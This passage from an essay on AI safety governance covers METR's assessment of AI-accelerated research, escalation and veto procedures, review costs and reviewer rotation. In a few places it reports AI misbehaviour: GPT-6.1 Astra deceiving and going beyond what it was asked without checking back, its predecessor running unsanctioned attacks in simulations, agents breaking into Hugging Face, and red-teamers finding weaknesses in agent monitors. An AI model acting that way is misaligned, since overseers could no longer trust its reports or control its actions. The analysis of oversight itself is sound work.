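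Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that including unreleased models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The newer internal models also made it less plausible that ability had jumped once with no lasting change in pace, which someone could have argued from the public models alone.

Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, this counts in the result's favour, because reviewers are more likely to miss a mistake that confirms what they already believe.

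### Did AI cause the speed-up?

A doubling from hiring or extra computing power would not meet Anthropic's threshold. METR confidently ruled out a faster increase in training compute as the explanation. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher said AI assistance had led people to try many more ideas, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

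If the total speed-up is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × (2 − 1) = 1.8

times the old rate. Someone who thinks that AI must cause the whole doubling would say that Anthropic had not quite reached the threshold. Cotra's summary of the policy asks only whether the doubling is "plausibly attributable" to AI, which seems an easier condition to meet.

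The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the pace in October 2026 with the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, whereas the policy uses the *fastest sustained* rate before AI made much difference. Anthropic had a relatively slow period before late 2025, which could make the later increase look larger. If the fastest sustained rate had been 15% above METR's baseline, a speed-up of 2 would be about 1.7 by the policy's measure. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but these uncertainties make "plausibly crossed" easier to defend than "crossed".

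News reports quickly drop such qualifications. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but doesn't mention the wide range or the restriction to well-specified tasks. Reviewers can put the range in the same sentence as the estimate, so that anyone quoting it would have to remove the range deliberately.

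### A verdict without most of its evidence

METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold confidential details "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe clearly without revealing what they covered.

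In the 2025 pilot, readers were missing a few technical details but could still follow nearly all of the argument. In November 2026, they could see the benchmark analysis, which was only part of the case. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from speeding up further. Readers therefore have to take METR's word for much of the answer to whether research will keep speeding up.

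Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer and one of its founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". According to Brinsa, he also acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and said readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

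Anthropic's reason for withholding the information is better than an ordinary appeal to trade secrets. If rapid automated research is dangerous, publishing instructions for it would add to the danger METR was trying to measure. But Anthropic also benefits commercially from keeping the same information secret, so an outsider can't tell how much of it the company removed for safety. In its account of the pilot, METR gave readers more help by saying whether it agreed with the reasons for each group of redactions.

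A second group of qualified reviewers could check METR's reasoning without making the evidence public. They would study the same confidential evidence, write down their own estimate before seeing METR's, and publish how far the two differed. This would reveal almost nothing about Anthropic's methods. It would show whether other experts drew the same conclusion from the company's data, but it would not catch errors in that data. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should ask to see the full report, and supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper to subpoena Anthropic. That would give elected officials the evidence, although they would still need experts to interpret it.

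## Escalating a disagreement and deciding who can stop work

METR published its view that Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed a threshold, but nobody had to rule on whether METR or Anthropic was right. When a release or training run depends on a disagreement inside a company, someone has to settle it. A reviewer who can't persuade the assessing team needs a set route to someone with more authority, because otherwise the outcome may depend on whom the reviewer knows.

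### The requests for pictures of Columbia's wing

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the shuttle Columbia took off, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and hit the left wing. Launch film showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the US Defense Department might have been able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board, which reported that August, found three separate requests for these pictures.

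| Date | Who asked | Whom they asked | Where the request stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 January | Bob Page, head of the group studying the launch film | Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager | Hale approached the Defense Department on 22 January, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the inquiry called off |
| 21 January | Bob White, a manager at a NASA contractor | Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager | Austin also contacted the Defense Department, and Ham's decision ended that inquiry too |
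| 21 January | Rodney Rocha, co-leader of the engineers assessing the damage | Paul Shack, an engineering manager | Shack told Rocha that the shuttle's managers were not asking for outside pictures |

Before calling off the inquiries, Ham tried to find out who had a "requirement" for the pictures. The managers she asked knew of none. She did not ask Rocha's team, which wanted the pictures but had sent its request through the engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command. Safety officials at NASA headquarters also heard about the request and left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

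Rocha wrote an email calling the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". He showed it to a colleague but never sent it, because he did not want to bypass his managers.

Without pictures, the engineers had to estimate the damage with software that NASA had calibrated on far smaller pieces of debris. They stressed the uncertainty, but on 24 January mission managers heard in a short summary that there was no threat to the flight. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing all seven astronauts.

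The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed barriers that kept safety information from the people who needed it, and an informal chain of command that operated outside NASA's rules. It also found that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, as they had at the Challenger teleconference. They needed evidence of serious damage to get pictures of the shuttle's wing, but they needed the pictures to get that evidence. A study for the board judged that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have been able to rescue the crew if NASA had discovered the damage early enough.

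Nobody weighed the engineers' full case and rejected it. If the engineers had made a written request to a named decision-maker, Ham would have had to hear from Rocha's team or at least record why she hadn't. They were asking for information, which would have taken few resources to get compared with what was at stake. A reviewer who asks for evidence should normally get it unless someone gives a written reason to refuse.

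### A route from objection to decision

NASA now has a procedure for what it calls a dissenting opinion. The two sides write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. They take the document to the next level of both the management chain and the separate technical authority. If they still disagree, the dispute can go as high as NASA's administrator.

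The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives its staff a similar right but uses a panel. An employee who disagrees with a safety decision can file a "differing professional opinion", which people who had no part in the decision then review. The employee can suggest candidates for one place on the panel, so a junior objector is likely to have at least one reviewer who takes the technical point seriously.

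An AI company could combine these ideas in five steps. The deadlines below are illustrative and suit a planned release.

| Step | Who acts | Time allowed | If time runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written objection | The reviewer, stating the disputed claim, the evidence and what would settle it | Until the scheduled decision, unless new evidence appears later | The decision goes ahead |
| Written reply | The head of the assessing team | 3 working days | The disputed work waits and the objection moves up |
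| Ruling | A named executive outside the project's management | 5 working days | The work waits and the objection goes to the board |
| Board ruling | The board's safety committee | 10 working days | The work waits |
| Outside authority | A regulator with the power to act or, failing that, an outside evaluator who can publish | Set by law or contract | The board's ruling stands |

The reviewer also has a deadline, so that a vague worry can't hold up a release indefinitely. Stating what would settle the disagreement also helps the assessing team, which may be able to run the missing test in less time than arguing would take.

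It is hard to find someone for the third step at an AI company because most executives own shares that gain from a successful release, even if they don't manage the project. A small company may have nobody suitable, in which case the objection should go directly to the board.

The board needs to read the objection in the reviewer's own words. Under OpenAI's announced arrangement, the company's leadership briefs its Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, on safety tests for major releases. The committee seems well placed to hear an appeal, but if the leadership had just rejected an objection, it would be briefing the committee on a dispute in which it was involved.

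In the United States, the last step of escalation is the weakest because no regulator decides whether a company may release a model. California's SB 53 does protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers to the authorities. An outside evaluator can make the disagreement public and leave customers, investors and legislators to respond.

### Advice, delay and veto

A reviewer who can only advise may object, but the company can ignore the objection. A reviewer with the power to delay can hold up the work until someone with authority answers the objection. A veto stops the work until the reviewer withdraws the objection or someone entitled to override the veto does so.

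How sure a reviewer should be depends on what the objection will cost. Let p be the chance that the objection is right, L the harm that stopping would then prevent, and C the cost of stopping. Stopping is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or p > C / L

Suppose the harm is 1,000 units, a week's delay loses 10 and cancelling the release loses 200. The reviewer should ask for the week if the chance of being right is above 1%, but should block the release only if it is above 20%. A reviewer with a 5% suspicion may achieve nothing if they can only advise, and should keep quiet if they can only veto. If they can delay the release, they can act on the suspicion, giving up 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 50.

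The power to delay is also the one most likely to produce evidence. During the week, the team can rerun a test or find a missing log, which may raise or lower p. If p doesn't change, the decider at least knows that the team tried to resolve the doubt and couldn't.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't impose even a short delay. The April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* lets OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) decide without the group's participation, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Such a rule has a sensible purpose, because a committee that failed to meet could otherwise hold up an urgent repair. A delay that expires after a few days would deal with that problem and still require the leadership to read the objection.

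### What happens when time runs out

If work goes ahead when the deadline for replying to an objection passes, a project manager who wants it to proceed can get their way by not replying. The default should therefore be that work waits, provided that waiting is safe, so that the manager has a reason to reply quickly.

Waiting isn't always safe. Columbia was already in orbit, and each day without a decision used up supplies that a rescue would have needed. A company that finds a flaw in a deployed model may also do harm by delaying the repair. In such cases the default should be the most easily reversible precaution, such as photographing the shuttle or restricting what the model can do, and deadlines should be set in hours.

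OpenAI made pausing the default after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new monitoring system that pages the safety, security and research teams when it flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. The teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

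This rule is strong because doubt leads to a pause. But OpenAI doesn't explain who decides if the research team thinks the alarm was false and the safety team disagrees. "Expected to pause" is also weaker than an automatic stop. The company could remove the ambiguity by letting any one of the three teams order the pause and requiring all three to agree before work resumes.

In the same statement, dated 18 August, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research systems, test them against attack and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. The company accepted considerable cost and delay. It did not say who ordered the pause or who could end it.

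### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof can decide a dispute even when both sides agree on the evidence. Imagine that a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous. A test catches 60% of dangerous models and never raises a false alarm, and this model passes it. The chance that the model is dangerous is then

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 4.3%

When a model's risks are highly uncertain, reviewers can't stop its release if they must show that it is probably dangerous, and the team can't release it if they must show that the chance of it being dangerous is below 1%. The company needs to choose between these standards before a dispute starts, because afterwards each side will know which one favours it.

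OpenAI put the burden of proof on the developers when it first tested Astra. After early tests, it could not rule out that the model had critical cyber capabilities, although the results did not show that it had them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), this was enough for the company to expand its testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Under the same standard, Rocha's team would have been given its pictures, since nobody could rule out serious damage to the wing.

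OpenAI later proposed applying this approach more widely. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. However, it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still working on the framework. Requiring a team to produce a document places only part of the burden of proof on it unless someone has also decided how convincing the document must be.

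### Stopping rules in clinical trials

Medical researchers settle many of these questions before a trial begins. In a large trial, the company and the doctors usually don't know which treatment is doing better until the end. A data monitoring committee of outside experts sees the interim results and recommends whether to continue. The committee and the trial's organisers agree on stopping rules before any results are available.

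Part of the reason is statistical. Researchers often accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference between two treatments when there is none. If they test at that level at five evenly spaced points in a trial and stop at the first positive result, the chance of a false positive rises to about 14%. One common remedy, the O'Brien–Fleming rule, requires much stronger evidence early on. With five looks at the data, the difference must be about 4.6 times its standard error at the first but only about 2.0 times at the last.

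Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a heart drug, shows such a rule at work. About 15,000 patients took part. By the start of December 2006, 82 of those taking the drug had died, compared with 51 in the other group. If the drug made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been equally likely to fall in either group, and the gap between the groups would have a standard deviation of

√133 ≈ 11.5

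The actual gap of 31 was 2.7 standard deviations, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. That crossed the limit in the trial's rules. On 2 December the committee recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial that day, although it had spent around $800 million on the drug.

The committee could only advise. Its advice was hard to resist because Pfizer had accepted the rule in advance and would have had to explain to patients, doctors and regulators why it was carrying on. An advisory reviewer at an AI company has much less influence if the company can wait until it sees the results to decide how to interpret them.

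AI companies can't copy the method completely. Deaths are easy to count and trials have comparison groups, while experts may disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive. Monitoring committees also use judgement when an unexpected harm appears. But a company could write down in advance how often a model may exceed its instructions in a given test, what increase over the previous model would stop a release, and how many times the team may try again.

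### Recording an override

An override is a decision to go ahead against a reviewer's objection. Companies need to allow overrides because reviewers are sometimes wrong. The danger is an override that nobody has to take responsibility for, as when people in a meeting move on to the next item without resolving the objection.

The person who makes the decision should sign it. The record should contain the objection in the reviewer's words, the reasons for rejecting it, any extra precautions, and the evidence that would reverse the decision. The decision should also have an expiry date. Without one, the company may treat an exception for one model as the standard for the next, as NASA did with damaged O-rings on the space shuttle.

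The reviewer should see the record before the work starts and be able to correct any misstatement of the objection. The board should receive the record at the same time, while the board can still reverse the decision. Any outside evaluator on the same assessment should also receive it. Other employees could receive a summary with dangerous details removed, because one of them may know something the decision-maker doesn't.

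In its framework, OpenAI promises to document the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation and the test results. For major releases, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead. The framework doesn't explicitly require the leadership to answer the group's objections in writing. It also doesn't explicitly require the leadership to tell the board when it rejects them, and the board is unlikely to reverse a decision if it doesn't know that anyone objected.

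To allow for urgent work, NASA's current rules let a project manager proceed "at risk" while a dissent is still moving up the chain, but the manager must inform the next level of authority. An AI company could allow the same for work that it can undo, such as a limited internal trial, but not for releasing downloadable weights.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked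 to do without checking back. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one about staying within its authorised scope and the other about reporting what it had done.

This is good evidence that an internal safety finding can stop a release at OpenAI even at an awkward time, the day before its annual developer conference.

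The episode is much weaker evidence about escalation. Jain gave the reasons in public, but that doesn't establish who made the decision. The *Preparedness Framework* assigned it to the leadership. The public accounts don't reveal what the Safety Advisory Group recommended, whether the board took part, or whether anyone argued for releasing the model. If everyone agreed that the model had failed, nobody had to override anyone, and the episode can't show what would happen to a lone objector.

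Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, praises the result but objects that a private company was "the one making this call at all". OpenAI had a financial reason to release the model, and a competitor in the same position might have done so. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough. That would give the escalation route a final decision-maker outside the company, but officials would still depend on someone to bring them the bad results.

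A new model could also match its predecessor and still be unsafe. On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already public, had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models.

Jackson reports that OpenAI will use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it works on the faults. This is reasonable, but it raises the problem that trial statisticians face with repeated looks at the data. If a dangerous model has a 20% chance of passing a test, and the team submits five versions whose results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

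1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

even if none of the changes made the model any safer. The reviewers who found the original problem should therefore choose new tests for each later version, and the company should report how many versions failed.

### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, Wang had helped lead the company's work on safety cases, and Balesni had worked on alignment tests.

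OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not publish details of what each person had done.

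Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in a letter to the Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required. They denied leaking information for a news article about AI designs that would be harder to monitor.

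Their individual accounts differ. Korbak had to work closely with METR while OpenAI was still developing its policies for an unprecedented investigation. Balesni was negotiating commitments between companies to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. He says he kept his managers informed, removed sensitive details before sharing material, and understood that senior people supported the work. Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting, and says IT failed to remove her access when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

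Korbak says OpenAI told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was told the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), an opinion article by supporters of AI whistleblowers.

Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish for legal or privacy reasons, and it has to control sensitive information about its models. An evaluator's access also depends on the company trusting people to handle secrets properly. But the researchers' explanations are more specific than the company's.

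Whichever side is right, the case shows the risk of relying on informal routes. Much safety work depends on an employee phoning someone at METR or mentioning a doubt to a director. If the limits on these conversations are unwritten, employees who see three people lose their jobs can't tell which conversation was the mistake, and their safest response is to have fewer of them. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers have become afraid to speak. They have a stake in the dispute, but people could become afraid even if OpenAI didn't mean to silence anyone.

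They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and preserve its ability to monitor its models. OpenAI started its pilots with outside evaluators in November, so the dismissals did not end that work. But Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees on an approved list, which gives employees clearer limits but rules out some of the conversations defended in the letter.

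Written rules would help both sides by listing what an employee may tell an evaluator without permission, who can approve the rest, and how quickly that person must answer. An employee who followed the rules would have a defence. Before a company dismisses someone who has recently raised a safety objection or worked with an outside reviewer, a board committee should check the evidence and hear the employee's reply. The three researchers' letter reached OpenAI's oversight bodies only after the researchers had lost their jobs. They wrote that nobody had asked them about one rumoured allegation, which concerned a board-level memo.

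### Do vetoes make reviewers timid?

A reviewer with a veto may hesitate to use it. Blocking a release costs the company money and makes enemies, and if the model would have been harmless, nobody can ever prove that the veto was worthwhile. Colleagues may also stop telling the reviewer about problems, or describe a change as too small to need review. They may tell more to a reviewer who can only advise, because that reviewer can't block their work.

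This is partly true. The earlier calculation shows that a reviewer should need more confidence to cancel a release than to delay it by a week, so some hesitation is good judgement. The New York Fed's examiners also feared that hard questions would make a bank less forthcoming. But they were timid without using a veto, and so was Rocha when he didn't send his email. Fear of a superior can also silence an adviser, and Columbia's managers bypassed engineers who had no power to stop anything.

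Organisations could make stopping work less dramatic by using a system like the one in Toyota's car factories, where a worker who sees a fault pulls a cord to call a team leader. The line keeps moving to the end of the work section and stops there only if the worker and team leader haven't fixed the problem. Workers can pull the cord often because most pulls don't stop production, and they don't have to be certain there is a serious defect before asking for help.

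A company could give its reviewers a similar power to order a short delay without having to prove that the model is dangerous. It could reserve the veto for conditions it set in advance, such as a missing test or a threshold crossed without the promised safeguards. Reviewers would then be applying a rule that the leadership had already accepted, so they would have less to fear from using the veto. Only the board should be able to override a veto, and it should have to do so in writing.

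People could still hide work from the reviewers. The company can make that harder by letting the reviewers decide what falls within their scope, and by requiring their signature before its systems will start a large training run or release a model. A manager who wanted to avoid review would then have to break a rule, rather than just fail to invite the reviewers.

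## Costs, delays and keeping knowledge

A company that lets reviewers hold up a release needs to know how much money and time review will take. Reviewers' pay is a small cost for a frontier AI company. Delays cost more, and the company also loses knowledge whenever an experienced reviewer leaves.

### What a review costs

METR's eleven-week assessment of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The reviewers held about fifteen interviews. The table compares this assessment with two shorter reviews, assuming a reviewer costs $10,000 a week in pay and overheads.

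| Review | Staff | Weeks | Person-weeks | Assumed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Anthropic's internal monitoring | 1 | 3 | 3 | $30,000 |
| Attack on OpenAI's internal monitoring | 2 | 3 | 6 | $60,000 |
| Pace of research at Anthropic | 2.5 | 11 | 27.5 | $275,000 |

In the OpenAI exercise, one person from METR and one from Redwood Research found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's agents for misbehaviour. This took six person-weeks, a small effort for such findings. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR has not verified this.

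The figures leave out the company's own costs. Its staff must answer questions, prepare data and check the report for secrets, and no company has published how long this takes. Companies also give METR free model access and tokens (the units in which they charge for use), as METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges. The eleven-week assessment was also narrower than METR had planned, because midway through Anthropic dropped a check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

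A permanent presence costs more. If all six members of METR's team at Anthropic worked there full time, they would cost about $3.1 million a year at the same rate. METR's $71 million in recent commitments would pay for about 137 person-years, before computing and other expenses. Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend at least $400 million a year between them on their partnership, but much of that comes from Anthropic, the company under evaluation.

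Other industries have paid for independent checks for decades. NASA set up its Independent Verification and Validation programme in 1993, following recommendations made after the Challenger accident. Its engineers work separately from the developers to find faults in the software of selected missions. In the early 2020s the programme cost about $39 million a year, or 0.16% of NASA's budget of around $24 billion. This covers only software, so NASA's total spending on independent checks is higher. American nuclear plants pay for their regulator, and in 2024 the annual fee was more than $5 million per operating reactor.

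### How long outside testers have had

Most outside testers have had between a few days and three weeks with a new model before its release. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen gathered the publicly stated times up to April 2026, using an AI model for research and checking only some entries by hand. The last two rows of the table come from METR's own summaries.

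| Model | Released | Tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days |
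| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

Under the EU's Code of Practice, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and test methods. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard says the same amount is often necessary for substantially new systems. Only GPT-5 came close among the models in the table, with METR first receiving a version of it four weeks before release. The table can't establish a trend, because many companies don't disclose testing times and different testers do different work. But METR's access to Anthropic's models seems to have improved, from about a week in early 2025 to two weeks in September 2026.

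A short access period limits what testers can attempt. Apollo Research received its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before the release. It gave no formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop. METR (2026) had ten business days with Opus 5.5, ran five tasks and called the result preliminary. It did not try to verify whether the model had crossed any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment.

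Longer reviews can examine such questions, but their results arrive late. On 5 November 2026 METR published its judgement of the risk from Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July, 113 days earlier. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

A long investigation can inform later, quicker ones. METR (2026) wrote its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, using limited access and some information from Anthropic. When it published them on 9 November, it referred readers to the eleven-week assessment, which covered an early version of the same model using much more internal information.

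### Fitting a review into the release cycle

Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate from the research group Epoch AI that major AI models come out about every 110 days. Anthropic now releases models more often than that. In 2026, METR published its summaries for Mythos 5 on 9 June, Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. If those dates are close to the release dates, the four models came out an average of 51 days apart, and the last two Mythos models came out 69 days apart.

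Suppose a model is ready for release as soon as its safety assessment is finished. A three-week review that starts at that point delays the release by three weeks. If the reviewers start on drafts two weeks earlier, the delay is only one week.

| Time between releases | Review starts after the assessment | Review starts two weeks earlier | Eleven-week investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 days | 19% | 6% | 70% |
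| 69 days | 30% | 10% | 112% |
| 51 days | 41% | 14% | 151% |

At the current pace, a three-week review that starts late would take up nearly a third of the time between two Mythos models, and an eleven-week investigation would last longer than the whole interval. Companies that release models faster gain more from starting reviews early.

Some early work will be wasted. If there is a 30% chance that changes to the draft force the reviewers to repeat a week's work, the expected delay rises from 7 days to 7 + 0.3 × 7 = 9.1 days, or about 8% of a 110-day cycle. This is still less than half the delay from a late review.

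Reviewers can do some of their work between releases. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a model as the most disruptive kind because they directly delay its release. Audits of the systems around the model, such as access controls and monitoring, usually don't delay it. A company could have reviewers test its monitoring well before a release and spend the last week only on evidence about the new model.

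Shortening a delay is usually worth more than saving on reviewers' salaries. If each week's delay costs a company $10 million in lost sales, three reviewers working for three weeks would cost only $90,000 at the earlier rate. Hiring three more would pay for itself if it shortened the delay by two hours. The company's main constraint is the number of people who can do the work, so it makes sense to use their time where it shortens the delay most.

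### How early drafts affect independence

Reviewers who comment on drafts end up partly checking their own advice. The assessment team also learns which arguments the reviewers find convincing. By the end, the reviewers and the team may miss some of the same problems.

In the earlier example, two reviewers each miss 20% of serious flaws. Both miss the same flaw 4% of the time if their errors are independent, and 8% of the time if the correlation between their errors is 0.25. If reading drafts raises the correlation that much, it shortens the delay by two weeks but doubles the number of serious flaws that both reviewers miss.

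It can avoid most of this loss by keeping one reviewer away from the drafts. Suppose this person reads only the final version, in the last week, and misses 40% of the remaining flaws because they know the system less well. If those misses are independent of everyone else's, the share of flaws that everyone misses falls to 0.08 × 0.4, or 3.2%. This is slightly better than the late review, with a third of the delay.

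Financial auditors do much of their testing before the client's financial year ends so that they can report soon afterwards, but American law forbids them to keep the client's books. AI reviewers could likewise ask for missing evidence and point out gaps in drafts, but let the team decide how to fill them.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

A company can also schedule a delay before anyone raises an objection. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build its successors (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, 2026). The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same.

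Anthropic's wait is a first step towards a rule that Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes for all frontier companies. He suggests that the law initially require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for models with significantly greater capabilities, and let a qualified agency lengthen it. Anthropic's wait is much shorter, though Amodei says it may grow. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep releasing models.

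METR had ten business days to test Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so a review of that length could fit inside the 14-day wait without delaying research any further. A 60-day wait would leave room for the 20 business days in the EU's Code, and a 90-day wait would leave room for an eleven-week investigation. But with 69 days between Mythos models, a company might release a model's successor before a 90-day wait had ended.

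Such a wait would probably have a modest effect on the pace of AI. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, modelled a company keeping to one throughout a period of rapid AI progress. The estimates are medians with wide uncertainty.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
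| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland supports the idea and thinks Anthropic will learn from practising it, but wants a longer wait than even Amodei proposes.

Anthropic has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027. According to Amodei, this let the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Lifland estimates that the delay will set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. If both are right, a delay can free a lot of time for safety work without slowing the company's research much.

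Amodei says Anthropic will extend the pretraining delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, but a 14-day wait can end before reviewers have finished. The wait would be more useful to reviewers if the company set 14 days as a minimum and also required a completed review before the model could work on its successors.

### When reviewers know the system too well

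How quickly a review can be done depends heavily on what the reviewers already know. Anthropic wants to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about the company's systems. An evaluator who has worked on the last three models knows which tests are unreliable and whom to ask. But that person has also spent months having lunch with the people who built the models, and has accepted many of their explanations before. A newcomer would question those explanations, but might spend weeks investigating anomalies that everyone else already understands.

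The company may also want to hire a reviewer who knows its systems well. Bot Mutiny reports that during the eleven-week assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and arranged for a colleague without this conflict of interest to review that person's work.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at factories in 66 countries, all by the same auditing firm. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before, but teams with more experience and training reported more. The firm did not assign its auditors at random, so other differences between the visits may partly explain these results. Still, the results suggest that a company should keep experienced reviewers and change what they review.

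*A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018) gives an idea of the size of the effect, using restaurant inspections in Florida from 2003 to 2010. Inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 12.7% to 17.5% more violations than inspectors on their second visit. The difference arose partly because some inspectors were stricter than others and partly because newcomers had fresher eyes. If the same were true of safety assessments, a returning reviewer would report 85 to 89 issues for every 100 that a newcomer reported. This probably underestimates returning reviewers, because a new inspector can recognise a dirty kitchen at once, while a new reviewer may need months to understand a frontier model's training.

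### Rotating auditors, examiners and inspectors

American law makes the partner who leads a public company's audit step down after five years. Researchers disagree about how much this helps.

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, used the American audit regulator's data on many listed companies. On average, they found no decline in audit quality as partners stayed longer, and little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. Audit hours fell over a partner's term, so rotation seems to require extra work at the start of each one. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found no change in how often companies misstated their accounts after a rotation, but companies discovered and announced more past misstatements, as one would expect if new partners notice old mistakes.

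In *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (2014), Lennox, Wu and Zhang found a larger benefit in China, which also has a five-year limit. Auditors there required companies to correct their accounts before publication more often in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. Partners may work more carefully when they know a successor is about to read their files. An AI company could get some of this benefit cheaply by naming each reviewer's successor in advance.

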